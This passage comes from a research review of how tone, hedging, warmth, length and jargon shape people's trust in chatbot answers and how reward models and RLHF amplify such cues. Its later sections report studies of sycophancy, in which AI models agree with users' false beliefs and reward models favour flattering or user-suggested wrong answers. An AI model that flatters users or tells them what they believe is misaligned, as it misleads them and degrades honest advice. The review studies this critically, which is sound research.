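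Most participants also saw high or low confidence indicated by a text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer accompanied by source icons. On a five-point scale, perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. There was no significant interaction between confidence and correctness. If the two effects add up, an incorrect answer with high confidence and a correct answer with low confidence would both score about 3.7.

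This result is stronger evidence that correctness mattered little than that confidence is powerful, because each difference is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants barely distinguished a safe starting dose from one five times as high. The effect of confidence was also much smaller than the effects of hedges in Kim, Liao and colleagues' study, which were 0.30 and 0.44 points. Participants in that study read hedged and unhedged answers one after another, which may have made the hedges stand out, while Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer each.

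The averages are also weak evidence about tone, because three of the four kinds of indicator did not change the answer's wording, and the fourth changed both its wording and its content. For instance, the low-confidence sentence about labetalol stated that not all the sources agreed, which is information about the evidence.

Participants then learned whether the answer was correct. Trust fell by an average of 1.4 points when the answer was wrong, and fell further if the wrong answer had been given with high confidence. This fits the calibration hypothesis, but trust in those answers may have started higher, so a larger fall doesn't prove that trust ended lower.

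Readers also disagree about what a confidence label means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so the user wouldn't need to. This belief may be one reason Sah and colleagues found that people check confident advice less.

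### A study in which tone hardly mattered

By contrast, Denecke and Gabarron found that accuracy strongly affected trust in their chatbot replies, but tone made little difference. The tentative replies sounded about as confident as the confident ones. Averaging the results for each kind of reply makes the pattern clearer.

| Kind of reply | Number of replies | Sounded confident (1–7) | Would follow the advice (1–7) |
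| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, confident wording | 5 | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5 | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 3 | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 2 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

Participants rated accurate replies about 1.3 points more confident than inaccurate ones, whatever their wording. The flat claim that heartburn is never dangerous scored 4.00 for confidence, lower than any of the accurate but tentative replies. Participants may have judged how confident a reply sounded partly by whether they believed it.

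Participants read complete replies to ordinary health worries and were least willing to follow the ones that were both confident and wrong. This seriously challenges the idea that a confident tone can make any advice persuasive. The calibration hypothesis predicts that a confident tone won't persuade readers who can see an error for themselves. The three confident errors may also simply have been the most obvious.

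The study can't show which explanation is right, because it didn't vary tone and accuracy independently or give the same advice in two tones. Everyone saw the replies in the same order, so earlier replies could have affected how people judged later ones. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the replies' accuracy themselves. They didn't check whether the two tones differed, and the "confident" reply about heartburn ended with a disclaimer.

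The study used so few replies that it could also have missed a real effect. Among accurate replies, willingness to follow the advice was almost the same for both tones, but it varied so much from reply to reply that confident wording could still have an advantage of up to about 0.7 points. Kim, Liao and colleagues found that first-person hedges had a 0.44-point effect on a five-point scale. That would be about 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

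### Do readers notice weak hedges?

Participants may also have overlooked the hedges in Denecke and Gabarron's tentative replies. The reply about the headache attributed it to "probably just" eye strain or dehydration, then gave a direct instruction to rest and drink water. Many readers could take this as confident reassurance, especially since "just" plays down the problem.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives some idea of which hedges people respond to. It measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question when different phrases introduced the answer.

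| Introductory phrase | Relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

An open admission of doubt cut reliance to 4%, while "most likely" produced about as much reliance as "I'm sure". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The differences between neighbouring phrases could therefore be due to chance, but the drop to 4% is far too large for that.

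In marketing research that Kim, Liao and colleagues drew on, Oba and Berger found that hedges implying a high likelihood, such as "probably", were more persuasive than ones such as "possibly". But some of Denecke and Gabarron's participants reportedly commented that "probably" and "maybe" lowered their confidence in the advice. Two language models sorted these comments without human checking, so it isn't clear how common this reaction was.

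An experiment could test the effect of a confident tone by giving the same advice in four versions: with no hedge, with "probably", with "I'm not sure, but" and with "definitely". Half the participants would rate whether the advice was correct, and the other half would estimate how sure the chatbot was. If the second group thought the chatbot was equally sure with "probably" and with no hedge, finding no difference in the first group's ratings of those versions would show only that the hedge was too weak to notice. The experiment should also vary where the hedge appears, because "this is probably eye strain, so rest" hedges the diagnosis but not the instruction.

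The experts who grade these versions should also judge how much certainty the facts support. If a chatbot can't rule out a dangerous cause of a headache from a short description, saying so is more accurate than firmly naming eye strain. A rater who prefers the hedged reply may therefore be responding to its substance. Preferring the firm reply is a mistake even if the cause turns out to be eye strain.

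## Testing the effect of warmth

Warm wording should raise an answer's empathy rating, but it may also make readers believe the advice. Studies have often found that people rate chatbots' answers as more empathetic than doctors'. Far fewer have tested whether warmth makes people accept wrong advice, and their results conflict.

### Which wording earns an empathy rating

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, which had 1,454 lay people rate answers from Ayers and colleagues' study, also examined how those answers were written. The researchers drew 65 of the original 195 questions at random and had eleven students code ChatGPT's and the physicians' answers for 13 features. Five or six students coded each answer, scoring each feature from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The students didn't know who had written the answers or what the study was for. The table shows most of the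 results, with the difference again given as Cohen's d.

| Feature of the answer | ChatGPT | Physicians | Difference (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seemed hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personal, showed active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraged follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
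| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validated feelings or expressed concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Praised the patient for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassured the patient | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |

The physicians' answers differed from ChatGPT's mainly in seeming hurried, which is hard to avoid in a reply a quarter as long. The two differed less in the features closest to warmth, such as validation, praise and reassurance. ChatGPT also gave more medical information and encouraged follow-up more often, which are both part of the advice itself.

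The researchers then grouped features that tended to occur together and checked which groups predicted higher empathy ratings. One group combined validation, reassurance, active listening, praise, attention to the patient's feelings and non-judgmental language. It predicted higher ratings for both ChatGPT's and the physicians' answers. Unhurried, collaborative wording also predicted higher ratings for ChatGPT's answers, while structure and encouragement to follow up predicted higher ratings for the physicians' answers.

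These feature groups explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for the physicians' answers and 22% for ChatGPT's. Only about 11 people rated each answer, so some of the unexplained variation is noise. As with length, differences between the patients' questions could also explain part of the link between these features and the ratings.

Some of the coded features involve medical content as well as manner. One patient, aged 28, feared a narrowing of the aorta and had read that people who don't get treatment in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure covers people who never get treated, and added that the patient would not "drop dead suddenly". This reassurance is also a medical claim, and a doubtful one, because the same reply listed aortic dissection, a tear in the artery that can kill within hours, among the possible causes of death. ChatGPT wrote that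 it was understandable to feel anxious, which makes no medical claim, but it never explained the figure. A matched pair of replies for testing warmth should therefore differ in sympathy but give the same level of reassurance.

Readers also rated the same answer as more empathetic when it was labeled as a physician's, whether ChatGPT or a physician had written it. The label raised trust too, by 0.36 points in both cases. But ChatGPT's lead in empathy was about as large under either label, so participants didn't seem to discount its wording for being machine-written.

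### How large is the chatbots' advantage?

Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found that AI answers scored 1.02 standard deviations higher for empathy than physicians' answers (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI answer would score higher than a randomly chosen physician's answer about 76% of the time, with a range of 62% to 87% across the confidence interval.

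This wide interval describes only the average advantage. The studies' results varied far more than chance would predict, with an I² of 73%, meaning that about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies. If the four studies had equal weight, the true advantage varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A new comparison could then plausibly find anything from no advantage to an advantage of two standard deviations.

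The individual results in the review vary a lot. In one study, GPT-4's answers scored 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the human answers scored 2.70. In a neurology study, ChatGPT's lead was 1.38 points on the Consultation and Relational Empathy measure, which is a small difference if it refers to the total score, which ranges from 10 to 50. The review also reports that raters found 45.1% of chatbot replies and 4.6% of physician replies empathetic. It gives the odds ratio as about 9.8, but that is the ratio of the two percentages, and the odds ratio is about 17.

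None of the ten studies in the review was a randomised controlled trial, and the raters included health professionals as well as lay people. More importantly, the pooled figure compares different writers, so it is weak evidence of how much a warm sentence would raise the rating of a given answer, and no evidence of whether that sentence would make people believe a mistake.

### A warm chatbot that is wrong half the time

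*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this more directly by varying warmth and correctness separately. It asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three randomly chosen questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could chat further with the chatbot, search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

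Half the participants saw a neutral chatbot and half a warm one. The researchers made the warm answers by having the model rewrite the neutral ones with emojis and emotional words. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral version seemed fairly warm.

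When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one (p = 0.030). Someone who would have accepted the neutral chatbot's wrong answer half the time would therefore accept the warm one's about 67% of the time. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result and suggest that warmth nudges people to trust the chatbot when they are uncertain.

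However, warmth raised agreement with right answers almost as much. It made the odds of agreeing about 1.9 times as high, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The difference between the two effects is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either. The experiment is therefore evidence of inflation, but not evidence that warmth made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warmth didn't significantly change how many questions people got right, as one would expect if the chatbot was right half the time and warmth increased agreement equally with its right and wrong answers.

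The evidence for inflation is borderline, because the effect of warmth on agreement across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077). After reading each answer, participants reported how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot, and the analysis adjusted for this. If warmth made the chatbot seem more capable, the adjustment would have removed part of warmth's effect.

Warmth didn't detectably change how often people checked the answers. Checking seemed to depend mostly on the person, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it. Three said it helped, and four counted it against the chatbot, including one who noted that the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful.

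### When warmth makes an assistant less persuasive

The same three researchers, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, found nearly the opposite in a larger experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Participants read experts' advice to set aside a budget for the project's risks, decided whether to approve it, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and made the decision and the rating again.

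The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. With half the participants, it showed warmth by praising their questions and using emojis. The researchers also varied whether it used analogies from the participant's own work, studies or hobbies to explain the arguments, which they call contextualisation.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched to rejecting the budget, among those who first approved it |
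| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral, no personal analogies | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, personal analogies | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, no personal analogies | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, personal analogies | 8.2 points | 56% |

The assistant with neither warmth nor personal analogies was the most persuasive. Without personal analogies, warmth reduced the assistant's effect on confidence by about 7.7 points, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 14.3. When the assistant used personal analogies, warmth seemed to increase the effect by about 4 points, but this could easily be chance, as could the average reduction of 1.9 points across both cases. Warmth had no detectable effect on trust in the assistant or on people's final decisions.

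The warm answers were also easier to read, scoring 33.9 on a standard formula against 26.4 for the neutral ones. When the researchers added readability and length to the analysis, the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant. Adding only readability shrank the estimate by about a third and made it less precise. This doesn't prove that readability was the cause, because warmth and readability changed together. Within each of the four groups, people who got easier answers weren't noticeably more or less persuaded.

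Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and that emojis can make a source seem less competent in formal settings. Both explanations are plausible for an assistant that disputes experts' advice on a flood budget. Praise and emojis are also fairly shallow forms of warmth. Acknowledging why someone is frightened might have a different effect, but neither experiment tested this.

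The flood experiment can't show whether warmth makes people believe wrong advice, because the researchers designed the scenario to have no right answer. But it is evidence against the idea that a warm tone reliably makes arguments more convincing.

### A friendly chatbot for community health workers

The most alarming figures come from rural India, where Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied 61 community health workers known as ASHAs. These women support mothers and newborns in their own villages. They had government training and about 15 years of experience on average, so they weren't ordinary lay users, although many had no more than a high-school education.

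The researchers showed the workers pictures of conversations with four chatbots that gave the same advice in different voices. A neutral chatbot only stated the advice. Another cited what most local ASHAs do, and a third gave the advice on behalf of the health department. The friendliest passed on advice from individual colleagues, as in "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said…" Each worker judged four answers, two to routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, and two to harder ones, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. The researchers deliberately made half of the chatbots' answers wrong. The table shows how often the workers said they would follow the advice.

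| Chatbot's voice | Routine, correct | Routine, wrong | Harder, correct | Harder, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| What most ASHAs do | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| A friendly colleague | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health department | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

Judging from the percentages, the workers accepted 34 of the friendly chatbot's 36 wrong answers (20 routine and 16 harder) but only 18 of the neutral chatbot's 33. That is a large gap, even for groups this small. However, the workers saw different questions, and some mistakes may have been easier to spot than others.

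Warmth may not explain the whole gap, because the friendly chatbot gave workers another reason to believe its advice by claiming that a colleague had said the same. One worker read that children who miss their measles and rubella vaccine at nine months shouldn't get it later. She had never heard this, but she thought it might be a new rule because the chatbot said that an ASHA from her own health centre had advised the same. To isolate the effect of warmth, the researchers would have needed a friendly chatbot that didn't mention colleagues.

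Surprisingly, the workers rejected almost all of the mistakes in advice given in the health department's voice. Some said the formal style reminded them of their training and made them check the advice against what they had learned. Most lay raters have no such training, so an official voice might well make them more likely to accept an error.

But when the workers compared chatbots two at a time, they chose the friendly one in 53 of its 61 comparisons and the health department's in only 11 of its 61. A developer who relied on these choices would have picked the chatbot whose mistakes the workers were most likely to follow.

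### A cheerful financial adviser

The data in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) don't fully support the claim that people trust a warm adviser more even when its advice is worse, although researchers often cite the paper as evidence for it. The 31 participants, recruited at a university, each played an investor with particular goals, discussed four shares with an AI adviser, and then ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in them. Each participant did this with two advisers, both based on a small language model from 2024. The researchers told one adviser to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and more reserved.

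Takayanagi and colleagues measured the quality of the guidance by correlating each person's ranking with a financial expert's. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings matched, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one.

The study reports no significance test for this difference, which could easily be due to chance. Correlations between random rankings of four items have a standard deviation of about 0.58. An average over 31 people therefore has a standard error of about 0.10, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.15, slightly more than the observed difference of 0.14.

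The evidence on trust is also mixed. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7, p = 0.005), but their emotional trust in the two was about the same (5.15 against 5.04). Emotional trust was significantly higher for the extroverted adviser only among people whose goals both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034). This isn't strong evidence, because it was one of 14 comparisons between the two advisers. Ratings of the advisers' competence hardly differed.

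The personalities differed in confidence and content as well as warmth. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and some participants described it as clear and assertive. The researchers also noticed that it tended to overlook serious drawbacks of an investment, so the people who liked it may have been responding to good news about the shares.

### Kindness is not the same as agreement

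A study of warmth also has to rule out sycophancy. Suppose that someone with a headache and disturbed vision tells a chatbot, "It's probably eye strain, so I'm going to skip the doctor." The chatbot can be kind or plain, and it can agree or disagree:

| | Disagrees with the user | Agrees with the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm | "I can see why you'd rather not go, and this must be worrying. You need to see a doctor today." | "That makes sense, and this must be worrying. You can skip the doctor." |
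| Plain | "You need to see a doctor today." | "You can skip the doctor." |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of warmth, and comparing the columns shows the effect of agreement. A study that compares only the warm, agreeing answer with the plain, disagreeing one can't separate the two effects. This problem is easy to miss because the word "validation" can mean either accepting that someone's worry is understandable or telling them that their decision is right.

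Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, they compared sycophantic and less sycophantic answers about personal conflicts. The sycophantic answers made participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these answers higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

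Those conflicts often have no agreed right answer, unlike many questions about medicine or tax. But the experiments suggest caution about studies in which a warm chatbot is rated highly. If it also sides with the user more often, its higher ratings may have little to do with warmth. Models trained to be warm can become more sycophantic, so their answers would be poor material for testing the effect of warmth alone.

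The experiments described above differ in how well they rule this out. The flood assistant never learned what the participant had decided, so it could not have been agreeing with them. The warm chatbot in the search experiment opened with answers the researchers had prepared in advance, so those answers couldn't depend on the participant's opinion either. But the extroverted financial adviser was instructed to be agreeable and talked freely with each participant. Of the first two experiments, one found a borderline increase in belief and the other found a decrease, so there is little evidence so far that warmth alone makes advice much more convincing.

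### Warmth as part of good care

Many clinicians would object to treating warmth as a source of error. According to *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, many studies have found that empathetic communication improves patients' experience and health. A frightened person may take in more of what a kind doctor says and be more willing to come back if the problem gets worse.

The Indian health workers described another benefit. One said she could ask the friendly chatbot about vaginal discharge, menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. Another had once typed 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100, and her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. After that, she stopped asking him about her mistakes, but she said she would ask a chatbot that spoke as the friendly one did. A chatbot that people are willing to ask could prevent errors, and ratings of its answers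 would not measure this benefit.

Warmth may help even if it makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's right and wrong answers alike, provided the chatbot is usually right. Suppose warmth raises acceptance of both kinds from 50% to 67%, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, people would then accept about 15 more right ones and two more wrong ones. Whether that helps overall depends on what the answers are about, since the harm from two more people ignoring a dangerous headache could outweigh the benefit of 15 more following sound advice about a cold.

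The benefits of warmth depend on what people do after reading an answer, which ratings don't measure. A researcher could test for these benefits by giving some patients a warm chatbot and others a plain one with the same medical content, then counting how many in each group mention an embarrassing symptom, ask a follow-up question or see a doctor when the chatbot tells them to.

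## Tracing the cues into reward models

A slight preference among raters for a cue such as length can greatly change how a chatbot writes. Simple formulas describe how the reward model learns this preference and how training amplifies it, well enough to estimate how much the chatbot's use of the cue could increase.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns wins and losses into scores. It gives every answer a reward, r, and assumes that

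log-odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = r(A) − r(B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins about 73% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its rewards make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

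This procedure doesn't distinguish manner from substance. In an invented example, raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time when it has 100 extra words. The log-odds are ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, so the best-fitting reward rises by 0.20 per 100 words. An answer with 200 extra words gets 0.40 more, which corresponds to being chosen 60% of the time.

A reward model can also favour a cue in a much larger share of pairs than people do, even if it has learned their choices correctly. These raters choose the shorter answer 45% of the time, but a reward model that fits them perfectly gives the longer answer a higher score every time.

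### How training amplifies a cue

Training aims for a high average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight, b, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It discourages the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The ideal trade-off gives each answer a new probability proportional to

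starting probability × exp(reward / b)

The new average of a feature, such as length, is the average over the starting model's answers with each one weighted by exp(reward / b). When rewards vary little compared with b, that weight is roughly 1 + reward / b, and the average becomes

new average ≈ old average + covariance(feature, reward) / b

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to get higher rewards.

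To continue the invented example, suppose the starting answers' lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words, length is independent of quality, and b is 0.1. The reward rises by 0.002 per word and the variance of length is 10,000, so the covariance is 20. Dividing by 0.1 gives an average increase of 200 words. (The formula is exact here, because length is normally distributed and the reward rises in a straight line.)

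If the starting answers averaged 300 words, the new ones would average 500, a length that only about 2% of the starting answers reached. Yet raters would choose a typical new answer over a typical old one only about 60% of the time. Halving b would double the 200-word increase. Real training often stops short of the ideal trade-off, so the actual increase may be smaller.

The same process amplifies good judgement. Suppose half the starting answers are correct and raters choose a correct answer over an equally long incorrect one 52% of the time. This gives correct answers 0.08 more reward, and at b = 0.1 training would raise the share of correct answers to 69%. If raters chose the correct answer 60% of the time, the share would reach 98%. If raters can't tell which answer is correct, correctness adds nothing to the reward and training improves only other qualities.

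A cue can become more common during training without affecting the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on an answer's quality, and a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait absent from every answer could not change. So if a chatbot's more accurate answers are also warmer, rewarding accuracy alone can make it warmer. An increase in a cue during training therefore isn't enough to show that the reward model favours it.

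### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how strongly length could dominate this process. They trained reward models on three datasets and used them to train versions of Llama-7B, an early open model. The table gives lengths in tokens, the word pieces that language models process.

| Source of preferences | Longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after training | Reward gain not explained by length |
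| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT, human choices | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange, upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, AI-generated preferences | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column compares answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, a set of general questions with long answers, the figure is 2%, meaning almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. This figure is unreliable because few of the old and new answers had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty, which kept the answers shorter, it was 15%.

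The researchers then replaced the WebGPT reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. The similar results suggest that the reward model had learned little except length, but training on length must also have changed something else that the judges liked. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more.

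### A formal result for sycophancy

The covariance argument applies to any feature of an answer, including warmth and a confident tone. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use it to work out when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs.

They first prove an exact version of the formula, in which a feature's average changes by its covariance with exp(reward / b) divided by the average of exp(reward / b), both calculated over the starting model's answers. Agreement on a given question therefore increases if and only if exp(reward / b) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. The change is small if the starting model nearly always agrees with the user or nearly always corrects them.

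When b is large enough, the condition is that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting answers. When b is smaller, a few high-reward answers can reverse the result. Suppose half the starting answers agree with the user, and each gets a reward of 1. The other half correct the user, and 1% of these get a reward of 10 while the rest get 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and at b = 10 their share rises to 52%. But at b = 1 their share falls to about 1%, because training strongly favours the few high-reward corrections.

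The researchers then trace the reward back to the raters. They measure rater bias as the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, this measure equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. Biased raters then produce a biased reward even when the model is fitted correctly.

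Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average reward favours correction. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so corrections receive a slightly higher reward on average.

If real choices don't fit the formula, the theorem requires a stronger bias. For example, suppose all the real and predicted choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average. The bias must then exceed 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22, to guarantee that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. A uniform 55% lean towards agreement is a bias of 0.20, so agreeing answers might still have the higher average reward, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee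 it.

Shapira and colleagues also tested three public reward models on questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For example, one user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and thought it could. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

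The researchers then sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This supports the theory's prediction about the direction of change. The size of the original reward gaps is less certain, because the model wrote the two kinds of answer under different instructions and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the apparent reward for agreement could be a reward for an encouraging or confident manner.

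They also suggest, without testing it, that the bias may be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat may mark down the correction because it seems wrong.

### Testing a reward model with matched pairs

A researcher can test a reward model with the same kind of matched pairs shown to lay raters, rewriting each answer twice, as in *RATE*. The average difference in reward between the paired answers is the model's inflation for the cue being tested, in log-odds.

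The next step is to show people the same pairs. If, for example, the reward model scores warm versions of headache advice 0.30 higher on average, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that people should choose the warm version about 57% of the time. If they do, the model has learned their preference correctly. If they choose it only half the time, the model has overstated the value of warmth. This comparison is better than counting how often the warm version scores higher, because that could be 100% of the time in either case.

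The test should also include wrong answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with five reward models, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. When the correct answer contained this hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also tended to score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, although the hedge was appropriate for a wrong answer.

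Reward models can also be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school maths problems from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model picked the correct solution over a wrong one more often when the correct one was wordy. Several newer models picked the correct solution less often when it was wordy, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length.

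Sycophancy remained in all five reward models. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, even though the test covered only questions they got right without the suggestion.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on matched pairs of responses. They examined five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning touching on many points without saying anything specific. In their example of jargon, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

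Following *RATE*, GPT-4o answered 100 questions per feature and rewrote each answer twice. Most questions on length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions each expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about language-processing research. Four reward models scored each pair of answers, and three people chose the version they preferred. For vagueness, the three were members of the research team.

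| Feature | Reward models scored the altered version higher | Most people preferred the altered version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Given the percentages in the table, disagreement on jargon would have been about 49% if the models' choices had been unrelated to people's. For sycophancy, the models' overall rate was similar to people's, but the two still disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs.

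The human choices are a noisy standard, because the reported agreement rates imply that all three people chose the same version in only about 16% of the length pairs. Some of the disagreement between reward models and people therefore reflects differences among the people themselves. But noise is unlikely to explain why people usually chose the shorter version while reward models usually favoured the longer one.

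That result also complicates the evidence on length and lay ratings. Padding is easier to notice beside a plainer version, and these participants had to write a reason for their choice, so someone who rates a single long answer may be less bothered by the padding.

The pairs weren't perfectly matched. In one published example, the longer answer adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, so the two answers differ in content as well as length. The published instruction for removing lists tells the model to remove agreeable language instead, apparently because of a copying error. If the researchers used that instruction, the results for lists would be hard to interpret.

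They also tried three commercial language models as judges. The models favoured the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so replacing lay raters with AI judges could make this problem worse.

To find where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices in the matched pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

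The researchers conclude that reward models may exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. Their evidence is suggestive, but even a reward model that had correctly learned a 65.5% preference for lists would score nearly every list higher if nothing else differed. The jargon result doesn't show exaggeration either. The reward models scored the jargon version higher slightly less than half the time. They penalised jargon too little by the standard of the people in the experiment, who disliked it far more than would be expected from the training data.

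### Three possible sources of the fault

A reward model can favour a cue because raters favoured it, because the cue correlated with quality in the training data, or because the model generalised wrongly from that data. People's choices between ordinary answers and within matched pairs help distinguish these explanations.

| Source of the fault | People comparing ordinary answers | People comparing matched pairs | Reward model scoring matched pairs |
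| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters' own bias | Favour the cue | Favour the cue | Higher score for the cue |
| Cue goes along with quality | Favour the cue | No preference | Higher score for the cue |
| Reward model's error | No preference | No preference | Higher score for the cue |

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, lists fit the first row, although a preference for lists may be reasonable if they make an answer easier to follow. Jargon partly fits the second row, because it was slightly more common in preferred answers but unpopular in matched pairs. Length looks most like the third, because its relation to people's choices was about the same in the training data as in the matched pairs, so the training data provided little basis for rewarding it. These conclusions are tentative because the choices in the training data and the matched pairs came from different people.

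Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which fits the research on processing fluency. When raters overlook errors in assertive answers, as in Hosking and colleagues' study, a reward model trained on their ratings learns not to penalise those errors.

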